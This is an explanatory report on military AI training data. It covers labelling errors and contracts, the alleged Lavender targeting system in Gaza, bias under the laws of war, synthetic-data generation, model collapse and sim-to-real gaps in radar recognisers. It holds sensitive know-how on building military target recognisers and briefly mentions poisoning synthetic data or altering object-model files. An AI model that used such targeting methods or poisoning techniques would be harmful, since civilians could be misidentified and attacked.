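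So two recognisers with nearly the same true accuracy can score 90.5% and 99%, and the one with the higher score calls every water tank a weapon. A team can sometimes notice this if it knows that 5% of the test labels are wrong. If those errors are independent, even a perfect recogniser will score about 95%, so a score of 99% suggests that the recogniser has learned the labellers' mistakes. But the team can't discover the error rate by adding another annotator who follows the same instructions, because that annotator would also call the water tanks weapons.

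### Who labels military images

Intelligence analysts know military equipment best, but there are too few of them to label millions of images. Labeling the 5 million frames in Ukraine's Avengers dataset at one minute each would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 50 people. Having a second person label every frame would double the time.

The US therefore buys much of this work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over Project Maven from the Pentagon in 2022. In July 2024 it gave Scale AI a one-year, $24 million contract to label data for Maven, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements* (2024). The notice describes the labels as "high-quality" but gives no measure of quality.

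That contract was a bridge to a much larger one called Sequoia, which NGA (2024) described as its largest labelling effort to date. Enabled Intelligence, which is also to train AI on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine, won Sequoia in September 2025. The contract is worth up to $708 million over seven years, made up of three years plus an option for four more (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). If NGA spent the full amount, it would average about $101 million a year, four times what it paid Scale AI, but actual spending may be much lower.

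Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* describes Enabled Intelligence as a specialist in labelling for classified systems and lists BAE Systems and the satellite company Vantor among its partners. Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort* reports that the contract winner must use "manual inputs", so people will still do the labelling.

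Annotators can work faster if a program draws the boxes first and they only correct them. This automated pre-labelling probably prevents some slips, but it makes kappa a less reliable measure of agreement. Two people who start from the same boxes and miss the same error will appear to agree, although neither judged the image independently. A team should therefore measure agreement on images that both people labelled from scratch.

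Drone crews can see things that an office annotator can't. A crew that watches a covered lorry fire a rocket can tell whoever labels the earlier frames that it is a launcher. But crews are busy, and they may have reasons to exaggerate. Ukraine awards its drone units points for confirmed hits, with more for a tank than for a lorry, and lets them exchange the points for equipment. Officials check the videos before awarding points, but a dataset labelled from unchecked crew reports would probably have too many vehicles marked as tanks.

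Supervisors can check annotators' work by slipping images with known answers into each person's queue, asking a senior analyst to settle disputes, and comparing a sample of labels with ground truth. Some of the images with known answers should be hard, or everyone will pass. The sample should also include enough labels from each class. If launchers make up one label in a thousand, a random sample of 300 labels has a 74% chance of containing none.

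Ground truth is easiest to get at a test site, where the team parked the vehicles itself. In war, the vehicles that infantry can reach and inspect are mostly wrecks near roads that the army has captured, so they are not a random sample.

### The reports about Lavender

The most serious allegations about labels concern people rather than vehicles. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham with the Israeli outlet Local Call, describes software that the Israeli military allegedly used to choose targets in Gaza. Its main evidence is testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer said it marked 37,000 people at its peak.

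The software reportedly learned from data about known operatives. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that it used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers label known members and leave everyone else unlabelled, whether or not they are members. The organisation infers this from a February 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and acknowledges that he may have been describing a related tool.

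Let y = 1 mean that a person is a member, s = 1 that the person is on the list, and x the person's recorded behaviour. If the list contains only members, and every member has the same chance c of being on it, then

P(s = 1 | x) = c · P(y = 1 | x).

Developers can estimate the left-hand side from the list. If c is constant, ranking people by that estimate also ranks them by how likely they are to be members. Both conditions are doubtful in intelligence work. An agency knows most about the members it has watched most closely, so c varies. If the list includes people who aren't members, the software learns to find more people like them.

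The officers alleged that the list did include such people. A source who had worked with the data scientists told +972 that they "used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely". He said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that this made the software more likely to select civilians by mistake. If he is right, the category was a bad one, because Hamas was Gaza's government as well as an armed group, and a pattern of phone calls doesn't show whether the callers are organising an attack or a rescue.

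According to the sources, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found the system 90% accurate, and the army then approved its sweeping use. The sample's size is not the main weakness, since with 300 people the margin of error would be only about 3.4 percentage points either way.

A bigger problem is what the staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the 90% both as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas" and as the share who belonged to its military wing, which are very different in law. If the checkers used the loose definition from the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a success, just as the faulty test counted the water tanks. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 marked people are affiliated with Hamas, but 150 of those do police or rescue work. Only 75% of the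 people marked by the "90% accurate" software would then belong to the military wing.

The error rate also depends on the score at which officers marked someone as a target. A senior officer, identified only as B., said that they attacked "at a lower threshold" on days when they ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of an operative included police and civil defence staff. Applying the 10% error rate to all 37,000 people marked, to conclude that 3,700 were marked wrongly, is therefore unjustified. Nor would that figure be a death toll, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked.

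B. attributed most of the mistakes to phones that militants had passed on to relatives or other people. Better labels wouldn't have prevented those, because the fault lay in the operating data. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting the model during operations.

The Israeli military denies using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one, in a statement published in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. +972's sources said that in the early weeks the check on junior targets often took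 about 20 seconds and only confirmed that the person was male.

Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement without the training data and the records of the sample. Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender and could not document when or where the military used such tools. The Guardian also reported the officers' claims, but The Conversation points out that it relied on the same sources, so its article is not independent confirmation. The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak give a similar account of the scoring in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with netzpolitik.org. However, Rehak says that what he knows about the data comes from journalists.

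The best evidence that doesn't depend on the unnamed officers is the 2023 talk, in which the speaker described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". That description is hard to reconcile with the broad denial, but it doesn't establish how anyone used the tool during the war or what was in its training data. The claim about civil defence workers in the training data comes from one unnamed person and remains unverified.

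### Bias and the duty to distinguish

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to attack only fighters, though civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. When in doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population reverses this presumption. Scoring alone doesn't seem to do that, because a commander could treat a high score as a reason to investigate someone who is still presumed to be a civilian. But a commander who uses the score in place of an investigation has abandoned the presumption.

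The Israeli statement is correct that membership of an organised armed group can make a person a lawful target. An army therefore has to determine who is a member, and can't substitute categories that are easier to see. It needs evidence that can show membership, such as orders a person has given or repeated observation of a unit.

In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) examine how mistakes about people can affect some groups more than others. Engineers often use "bias" neutrally for any skew, as when a self-driving car trained in London works best in London. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that governments reserve the term "bias in military AI" for skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on characteristics such as race, gender or class. On that definition,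 mistaking water tanks for guns is a fault but not necessarily a bias. It becomes a bias if, say, only poorer villages have to carry their water by truck, because the mistake then affects mainly poorer people.

Bias can come from society, from the way data is processed and algorithms are designed, and from the way people use the system. Bias from society can get into a dataset even if every label is right. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, of whom 100 belong to an armed group, but the intelligence service has watched one district more closely and has identified 60 members there and 20 in the other. Software trained on this list can learn to rate people in the watched district as three times as likely to be members, on average, although membership is equally common in both. All 80 people on the list are members, so checking their labels would reveal no mistake.

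Labelling is part of data processing, in which developers also choose proxies, measurable substitutes for things they can't measure. Blanchard and Bruun warn against using age, gender or race as a proxy for combatant status. +972's sources described a crude example, a check that the target is male, which removes women whom the software marked by mistake but doesn't protect male civilians. Bias can also grow during use. A system that learns from its users' choices may adopt their prejudices, and users may trust its output because it seems objective.

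If such a system mistakes civilians for fighters and nobody corrects the error, the resulting attacks may breach the duty to distinguish between the two. Blanchard and Bruun add that the attacks may breach the ban on adverse distinction, which forbids discrimination in how the laws of war protect people. Mistaking a fighter for a civilian endangers the army's own troops. Systems can misclassify objects too. A decision-support system whose developers treated Western churches as typical of protected buildings might fail to recognise protected buildings elsewhere.

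After reviewing the literature and interviewing experts, Blanchard and Bruun call the humanitarian consequences of military bias relatively underexplored. Most of their military examples are hypothetical rather than measured. Measuring this bias would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a recogniser misclassifies 4% of civilians in one group and 2% in another, testers would need about 1,140 civilians from each group. They would also need to know that all of these people were civilians, and often nobody investigates this after an air strike.

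## How synthetic data are made and combined with live data

Synthetic data come from a simulator, a rendering engine or a generative model instead of a sensor. Developers use them to avoid labelling errors and to fill gaps in coverage.

Augmented data are live examples that a program has altered, for instance by flipping, blurring or darkening a photograph. An augmented picture of a tank keeps the label that an annotator gave the original, even if that label is wrong. Flipping a picture taken from the ground also can't produce a view from above. The line between augmented and synthetic data isn't sharp, because developers also paste rendered tanks into live photographs or use a generative model to repaint a summer scene as winter. Mantellassi's 2024 UNIDIR report, *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, distinguishes fully synthetic datasets from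 partially synthetic ones, in which synthetic values replace a small part of a live dataset, and from hybrids that blend synthetic and live data.

### Simulating the physics of a sensor

Physics-based simulation calculates what a particular sensor would measure, and it can work without any live examples. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), an earlier UNIDIR primer, notes that physics alone can produce data on how weighted dice fall.

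To simulate a thermal camera, engineers build a three-dimensional model of a vehicle and assign a material to each surface. A program works out each surface's temperature from the engine, the sun, the wind and the ground, and then the radiation that reaches the camera:

L = τ[ε B(T) + (1 − ε) L_env] + L_path.

B(T) is the radiation a perfect emitter at temperature T gives off, and ε is the fraction of that radiation the real surface gives off. L_env is the radiation arriving from the surroundings, some of which the surface reflects. The air lets through a fraction τ of the radiation leaving the surface and adds its own radiation, L_path. The program then adds the camera's blur and noise.

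The method depends on engineers knowing the materials and temperatures. At about 27 °C and a wavelength of 10 micrometres, a five-degree error in temperature changes the calculated radiation by about 8%. An army can measure its own tanks, but it may have to guess how an enemy launcher's exhaust runs and how well its engine deck is insulated.

A program simulates SAR by tracing radio rays as they bounce between surfaces, adding up the echoes and forming an image from them. Many such radars use a wavelength of about three centimetres, so a surface misplaced in the model by less than a centimetre can make two echoes cancel when they should reinforce each other. The ground also causes errors, because vegetation is harder to model than steel.

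The program knows where every surface is, so the class, the box, the exact outline and the distance all come free as labels.

### Rendering from three-dimensional models

Rendering starts from similar models but is meant to produce realistic images in visible light, usually with software made for films or video games. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) used rendering to make satellite images of aircraft. Its simulator built terminals and runways from map data and overhead photographs of 15 real places, then passed the result to a game engine, which added aircraft and varied the vegetation, weather, sunlight, time of day and viewing angle. This produced 50,000 images with about 630,000 labelled aircraft, compared with 14,700 that people labelled by hand in the live part of the dataset. The synthetic labels also included each aircraft's exact outline, which the live labels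 did not.

A renderer can label objects automatically, but it still needs a rule for which objects to label. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025) rendered warehouse pallets and gave a bounding box only to those at least 25% visible, to match the rule they had used for their photographs. Without such a rule, a renderer would label even a pallet with only one visible pixel.

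Rendering depends on accurate object models and on the designer arranging the scenes sensibly. Rendered surfaces also tend to be too uniform. In their review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, the Dutch and Swedish defence researchers Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) describe evidence that synthetic images vary less than photographs in their finest detail, probably because synthetic textures are more limited.

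### Generating images with a trained model

A generative model learns from existing images how to produce new ones. Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes an image x₀ with random noise:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · noise,

where a_t falls from 1 (the clean image) towards 0 (pure noise). A network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, guided by a written description.

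General-purpose image generators are trained on few images of military vehicles and tend to get the details wrong. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes one solution. The team used 8 or 24 photographs of each of 15 vehicle types and captioned them with one model. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the generator for each type by adding a small set of trainable parameters. Each copy made 150 images from new scene descriptions written by a language model.

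The labels are less certain here than in a simulator. Another program found the "military vehicle" in each image and drew a box around it, and the class was the vehicle type that the generator had learned. If the generator draws a Boxer armoured carrier with the wrong turret, the label is still "Boxer".

Generators can also fail to follow prompts. The team asked for a Boxer in three-quarter view, partly hidden behind boulders, but the generator produced neither the view nor the concealment, and mostly showed the vehicle from the front or slightly to one side. When the team also supplied an outline taken from a rendered vehicle, the images matched the requested pose, and the team could reuse the renderer's bounding boxes. But this required a three-dimensional model, which the generator was supposed to make unnecessary.

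### Why armed forces use synthetic data

The most obvious reason to use synthetic data is that some equipment is rare. An army with drawings or a few photographs of a new launcher can make thousands of pictures of it before its drones have filmed one. Other scenes are too dangerous to stage, such as two aircraft about to collide. Deng's example is people sheltering from a flood on their roofs, whom a rescue drone should recognise but who seldom appear in recordings.

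Synthetic data also let developers control the conditions shown in the images. In the coverage example, the drone's live images covered only half of the 24 combinations of season, background, angle and occlusion. Bay and colleagues rendered about 250 images an hour on one personal computer. At that rate, a team that had already built the scenes could make 1,000 images of each combination in four days.

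The same control also helps teams find faults. Deng describes a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which a classifier did worst on images taken from directly above, perhaps because it was trained on images taken from the ground. A team can measure such a weakness by rendering one tank from a series of angles and changing nothing else. Hofmeijer and colleagues call this using synthetic data as a probe, and warn that the conclusions are only as reliable as the simulation.

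Secrecy is another reason to use synthetic data. Mantellassi suggests that allies could use synthetic datasets as a shared basis for joint projects, without handing over recordings that reveal their sensors or positions. This works only if the synthetic data don't reveal secrets too. A vehicle model accurate enough for radar simulation may itself be classified. Diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images, which is why Deng calls them the least private type of image generator.

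### UNIDIR's reservations

Both UNIDIR reports describe synthetic data as useful but not a solution to poor data. Deng warns of a "reality gap", because a network can learn to exploit small differences between the simulation and the real world. Synthetic data can also amplify a bias in the live data they come from, and beyond some point adding more makes the trained system worse. An attacker can poison synthetic data, though less easily than recordings from places the army doesn't control. Deng thinks these dangers also exist with live data but may become more widespread with synthetic data.

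Mantellassi is more concerned with responsibility. Whoever makes the synthetic data, often an outside company, is one more party that could have caused an error, which makes the source of the error harder to trace. At the time of the report, no international standard existed for generating synthetic data or judging their quality. Mantellassi also notes the argument that strict guidelines could come too early, since they should rest on established good practice, which the field may not have yet.

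Deng relied on published work and interviews with two specialists, and Mantellassi summarised a half-day seminar, so neither report contains new experiments. The warning about quantity has some experimental support, however, because Bay and colleagues found that large amounts of realistic synthetic data lowered performance on unusual pallets.

*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on relevant photographs from the collection a generator had learned from performed consistently better than classifiers trained on the generator's images. So a team with access to that collection should probably try the relevant photographs first.

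### Three ways of combining the sources

In the first method, a network trains on synthetic data and then on live data. The second stage can correct errors that the network learned from the simulator, but the network may also lose what it learned about conditions that only the synthetic images contained.

The second method mixes both sources throughout training and minimises a weighted loss:

loss = λ · loss on live images + (1 − λ) · loss on synthetic images.

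Without adjustment, λ is the live share of the dataset. In its smaller experiment, the TNO team had 120 live images and 2,250 rendered ones, which would have made λ about 5%. The team repeated images so that each source supplied roughly half of the training examples, which meant the network saw each live image about 19 times as often as each rendered one. Heavy repetition makes it easier for a network to memorise the few live images.

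Bay and colleagues compared these two methods using 160 photographs and 500 rendered images. Training on synthetic images first usually did better, but the differences were small and sometimes within the variation between repeated runs. The team tested on only 20 ordinary photographs and 20 unusual ones, and calls the results descriptive. Among the synthetic images, half-realistic scenes helped most with ordinary pallets, while highly random ones, with surfaces such as animal fur, helped most with pallets of unusual colour or position.

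The third method adds synthetic images only for conditions missing from the live data. This requires fewer synthetic images, but it can create a shortcut. If every image of a howitzer in snow is rendered and all the other images are live, the network can learn that anything that looks rendered is a howitzer. To prevent this, the team should also render other vehicles in snow and howitzers in summer. The team can check for the problem by treating the image's source as another condition and counting the images in each pair, such as "howitzer, live" and "lorry, rendered".

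### How much synthetic images add

*RarePlanes* was an early test of synthetic training followed by live training. Shermeyer and colleagues tested their detectors on live satellite images. Average precision in finding aircraft was 96.8% after training on all the live data, 87.0% after training on synthetic data alone, and 95.3% after training on synthetic data followed by about a tenth of the live data. Sorting civil aircraft by size (small, medium or large) was harder. The scores were 92.2% with all the live data, 59.1% with synthetic data alone, and 89.2% with the combination. The detector trained only on synthetic images sometimes mistook snow patches and ground markings for aircraft.

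Shermeyer and colleagues concluded that synthetic data greatly reduce the need for labelled live data. But they didn't report results for a detector trained on the same tenth of the live data without synthetic images. That detector might have scored 95% as well, or 80%, so it is unclear how much the synthetic images contributed.

The TNO paper *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* includes the missing comparison. It tests detectors on 449 live photographs of the 15 vehicle types, with three training runs for each mixture. "Guided" images are those the generator made from a rendered outline.

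| Training images | 8 live photographs per type | 24 live photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Live only | 62.9% | 83.1% |
| Generated only | 48.8% | 57.7% |
| Live and generated | 70.9% | 85.9% |
| Live and guided | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| Live and rendered | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| Live, rendered and guided | 82.7% | 89.3% |

With eight photographs of each vehicle type, the best mixture with synthetic images raised average precision by almost 20 points, about as much as adding 16 more photographs of each type. With 24 photographs per type, the same mixture added only about six points.

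Training on rendered images alone gave the lowest score, 26.6%, but adding them to live images worked better than adding ordinary generated images. The team's likely explanation is that the renderer supplied more viewpoints and shapes. The generator was trained on the same vehicle photographs as the detector, so it had less to add. A buyer who ranked synthetic datasets by how well they work alone would have chosen the wrong one to combine with live images.

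The experiment used a little more live data than it appears to, because the team used another ten photographs per type to choose the best version of each detector during training. Even the results in the "8" column therefore depend on 18 photographs per type. The test photographs came from the same web collection as the training ones and mostly show vehicles close up, which is also how the generator tends to show them. The detectors improved mainly at telling similar vehicles apart, and this improvement may not carry over to a vehicle that fills 20 pixels in a drone's image.

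### Repeated training on generated data

If developers train each new generator on the output of the previous one, the results tend to get worse. Researchers call this model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes it to three errors that build up: each round uses only a finite sample, the model cannot represent the data exactly, and training doesn't find the best possible parameters.

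The first error appears even in a very simple model. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to n measurements, draws n new values from the curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. With the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance after t rounds is

σ²(1 − 1/n)^t.

With 100 values per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The extremes disappear first. In a set of vehicle images, those would be examples like a launcher under an unusual net or a tank on its side. All of the shrinkage in this formula comes from the fit, which slightly underestimates the variance each time. A corrected fit would keep the expected variance constant, although chance errors would still eventually narrow the curve in most runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports more generally that biased estimates speed up collapse.

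Keeping the live data changes the result considerably. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) analysed linear regression, in which a program fits a straight-line relationship. When each round's synthetic data replaced all earlier data, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds. When every round's data joined a growing pool that still contained the live data, the newest data made up only 1/i of the pool in round i. Their noise then contributed in proportion to 1/i², and because

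1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64,

the error never exceeded about 1.64 times that of the first model.

That guarantee doesn't extend to every model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that sufficiently well-behaved models can avoid collapse when data accumulate, but that others collapse severely even then. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even without collapse, a pool that fills up with synthetic data can produce a worse model than the live data alone.

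*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The proof is compatible with TNO's gains from mixtures that were half synthetic or more, because it concerns a fixed share of examples that follow a wrong rule. No repetition is involved, and collecting more data of the same mixture doesn't dilute the mistake. This matters most to a developer with plenty of live data, since a team with eight photographs has larger errors to fix.

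Some of the disagreement also comes from differing definitions of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if its error is much higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a recogniser could count as collapsed even though synthetic images had improved it. The comparison is no use to an army that can't film the launcher, because it couldn't collect thousands of live images to train on instead.

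A new generator can collapse in this way if a team fine-tunes it on old generated images, possibly without knowing it. Collections of military vehicle photographs from the web, like those TNO used, are increasingly likely to include generated images. A renderer can't collapse in this way, however often it is used, because it doesn't learn from its own output.

### Provenance of synthetic images

To keep live data in the mixture, a team has to know which images are live. The provenance record should therefore mark every synthetic image and state how it was made. For a rendered image, the record needs the simulator's version, the object models, the scene's parameters and the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. For a generated image, it needs the generator and its fine-tuned parameters, the written description, the seed, the parent photographs and the program that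 drew the box. Bay and colleagues published their scripts, seeds and a full list of assets, which is more than many suppliers provide. A team should also keep the images' hashes, since the same seed can give slightly different pictures on different hardware.

Suppose a modeller gives a launcher four axles instead of three, and a team renders 40,000 images from that object model. Every image will have the same error, but an ordinary label check won't find it because the boxes and class names are still correct. If the team recorded which object model each image came from, it can delete or remake all 40,000 in an afternoon. An attacker who altered the object model's file would also affect every image, so the team should verify the file's hash before each rendering run.

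If a photographed howitzer turns out to be a wooden dummy, the dataset's editors must also withdraw any "howitzer" images generated from the photograph. A test photograph must never be used to generate training images, because the recogniser would then be trained on a version of the test. The record of the generated images should also include any limits on how the original footage may be used.

Mantellassi asks for openness about why, how and by whom a synthetic dataset was made, so that a buyer can judge whether it reflects local conditions. A supplier may refuse because its object models are secret, but it could still disclose the range of every parameter. For example, a buyer who saw that the simulated snow was never deeper than ten centimetres would know to test the system in deeper snow first.

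## The gap between simulated and live data

A component trained in a simulator usually performs worse in the real world. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap, a term that also covers the differences that cause it. The size of the loss depends on the task as well as the simulator. In Shermeyer and colleagues' satellite experiment, the loss was more than three times as large for sorting civil aircraft by size as for finding aircraft.

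Some differences are in appearance, or how a given scene looks to the sensor. Radar images, for example, have a grainy texture called speckle. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that one widely used set of simulated radar images models the ground as a single uniform rough surface, so its speckle and ground brightness differ noticeably from those in measured images.

Simulated and live data also differ in content, meaning which scenes occur and how often. A simulated countryside may have tanks on every road but no combine harvesters, and a recogniser trained on it could mistake harvesters for tanks at harvest time.

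Simulated data can also differ from live data in dynamics, or how things move. A simulated lorry may take corners without slowing down, and simulated soldiers may walk in straight lines at a steady pace. This hardly matters for a recogniser that works on single pictures, but it does for a tracker that has to predict where the lorry will be in two seconds.

The last difference between simulated and live data is in how the adversary behaves. A simulated crew drives the route a programmer set, while a real crew may park under trees when it hears a drone. Engineers can measure differences in appearance by filming a vehicle and comparing the footage with a simulation of the same view, but they can't make the same comparison for an enemy's behaviour in a war that hasn't started.

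### A bound on the live error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a model can do on one source of data if its performance on another is known. Their own examples were spam filters and product reviews, but the result applies equally to simulated and live images. For a recogniser h that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher,

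live error of h ≤ synthetic error of h + ½d + λ.

The synthetic error is the share of simulated images that the recogniser gets wrong. A team can measure this error as precisely as it likes, because the simulator supplies unlimited labelled images.

The distance d measures how different simulated and live images are for models of the type in use. Any two such models disagree on some fraction of simulated images and some fraction of live ones. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models, so ½d lies between 0 and 1.

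The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve on simulated and live images. If the simulator's T-72 has the turret of a T-62, some simulated images labelled "T-72" will look just like live images of a T-62, and no model can label both correctly.

The proof compares h with the best single model, h*. On live images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on live images than on simulated ones, by the definition of d. On simulated images, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

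To estimate d, a team can train a second model to tell simulated images from live ones, which requires no labels from the field. If this model mistakes a share a of the simulated images for live ones and a share b of the live images for simulated ones, then

½d ≥ 1 − (a + b).

If a model trained to tell live images from synthetic ones gets 10% of each kind wrong, ½d is at least 0.8. For a recogniser with a 3% error on synthetic images, the right-hand side of the bound is then at least 83% plus λ, so the bound can't guarantee a live error below 83%. The right-hand side may be higher still, because another model might separate the images better. Bringing the guarantee down to 15%, even before adding λ, would take a simulation so good that no model of this type could tell the two kinds apart more than about 56% of the time, when guessing gives 50%.

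The full theorem also adds a term for estimating d from a limited number of images:

4√( (2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where m is the number of images of each kind, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and V measures how flexible the model is. With 100,000 images of each kind, 95% confidence and a V of one million, which is modest for a modern network, the term comes to about 62. An error rate can't exceed 1.

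The λ term is harder to deal with because measuring it requires labelled live images. Ben-David and his co-authors point out that a team with enough of those would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. In their experiment on product reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible. That assumption is reasonable for reviews, since "excellent" is praise for both a book and a saucepan, but it is much riskier for a simulated launcher that nobody has compared with the real one.

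Later theorists have improved on the bound without solving these problems. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) listed 25 published bounds of this kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated the value of its whole bound. They calculated four versions, on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and every one put the upper limit on error above 100%. A refinement that sets aside some of the training data made some of the bounds informative. But the calculation assumes that an image has the same correct label in both sources, and that any image that can occur in the field can also occur in training. A tank with a welded cage breaks the second assumption if the simulator has no cages.

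Even when the bound guarantees nothing useful, the recogniser may still work, because the model that separates live from simulated images may rely on speckle, which the recogniser might ignore. The bound is also more useful for ranking sources of training data than for certifying performance. In the review experiment, the estimated distance alone exceeded one half for books and DVDs, yet training data from more distant products led to more errors. A team could therefore use the estimate to choose between two simulators, but a commander couldn't use it to predict how often the recogniser will be wrong.

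### From SAMPLE to Salsa

Radar offers the most thorough experiments on the gap, because researchers have simulated the same ten or so vehicles for years. In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a set of about 1,300 pairs of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten vehicle types. Each pair consists of an image from the MSTAR measurements and a simulated copy. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains that its makers wanted to study the effects of simulation alone, so they removed every other difference they could. Even a small hatch can change the radar echo, so they compared their computer models with photographs and notes from the original measurements, and moved doors, hatches and equipment until everything matched.

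Networks trained on measured images scored almost perfectly on other measured images, but training on the simulated copies caused a "dramatic performance hit". Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) recovered much of the loss with general training techniques, such as adding random noise to the images. An ordinary network trained on simulated images scored 64% on the measured ones. The best combination of techniques raised the score to 91%, and averaging several networks raised it to nearly 95%.

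Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, argued that SAMPLE had made the problem too easy. Its makers had shifted each measured image until the vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulated copy. Nobody could do that in the field, because finding the right copy requires knowing what the vehicle is. Camus and his co-authors undid the shifts and added measured images of T-72 and BMP-2 variants that the simulation had not modelled. The best score dropped from 91% to 49%. Randomly shifting the vehicles in the training images by up to five pixels raised it to 66%.

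They also made a deliberately imperfect training set with MOCEM, a simulator that the French company Scalian DS develops for France's defence ministry. They downloaded one ready-made model of each vehicle type and left most of the errors in. The bulldozer's blade was raised, but it lay on the ground in the measured images. The ZIL-131 lorry was 40 centimetres too long and had no winch. A log on the back of an anti-aircraft gun had the radar properties of metal. The simulated images used depression angles of 16, 17 and 18 degrees, while the test set was MSTAR's usual 3,203 measured images at 15 degrees.

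None of the earlier techniques scored above 27% on this test, or above about 54% with random shifts. Yet training had gone smoothly every time, so a team without measured images would have seen no sign of trouble. The researchers' own method reached 75%. It combined random changes to the simulated radar and ground with adversarial training, which adds small disturbances calculated to mislead the network so that it learns to resist them.

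*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, October 2025) compares two simulators from the same company. MOCEM searches a vehicle's shape for features that reflect radar strongly, such as plates and corners, and calculates the echo of each with a formula. Salsa, which is newer, uses ray tracing. The comparison used the same vehicle models, materials and training method for both. Networks trained on MOCEM images scored 80.6% on the MSTAR test, those trained on Salsa images 86.4%, and those trained on both 87.9%.

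The first difference, of almost six points, is good evidence that the choice of simulator matters. The 1.6-point gain from combining simulators is less certain. It amounts to about 50 of the 3,203 test images, many of which show the same vehicle from almost the same direction. The paper does not report the spread over repeated runs or a result for a larger set of images from Salsa alone.

Radar pulses bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it, so the same tank gives different echoes on tarmac and on a ploughed field. In August 2026 the group simulated this effect in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), producing 21,600 images for each of several kinds of ground. Networks trained on images without these bounces scored 77.9% on MSTAR. Training with a perfectly flat surface gave 79.4%, and training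 with each of nine rough surfaces gave between 82.3% and 86.4%. Trained on all nine rough surfaces together, a single network averaged 86.5% and a group of five reached 87%.

The mixture did no better than the best single ground, but it is the more useful result because the researchers could identify the best ground only from scores on measured images, which an army that needs a simulator may not have. Salsa was also fast, making the 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card, so producing and labelling the images now takes less time than training the network.

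| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE, simulated, ordinary network | SAMPLE, measured | 64% |
| SAMPLE, simulated, best techniques | SAMPLE, measured | 91% |
| SAMPLE, simulated, best techniques | The same without the shifts, plus new variants | 49% |
| MOCEM (2022) | MSTAR, measured | 75% |
| MOCEM (2025) | MSTAR, measured | 81% |
| Salsa (2025) | MSTAR, measured | 86% |
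| MOCEM and Salsa (2025) | MSTAR, measured | 88% |
| Salsa, nine grounds (2026) | MSTAR, measured | 87% |

### What 88% on MSTAR leaves unproved

The 88% accuracy of networks trained on simulated images is in one respect more trustworthy than the 99% that networks reach after training on MSTAR itself. The simulation-trained networks can't identify targets by MSTAR's grass, because they never saw that grass in training and the simulated ground varied at random.

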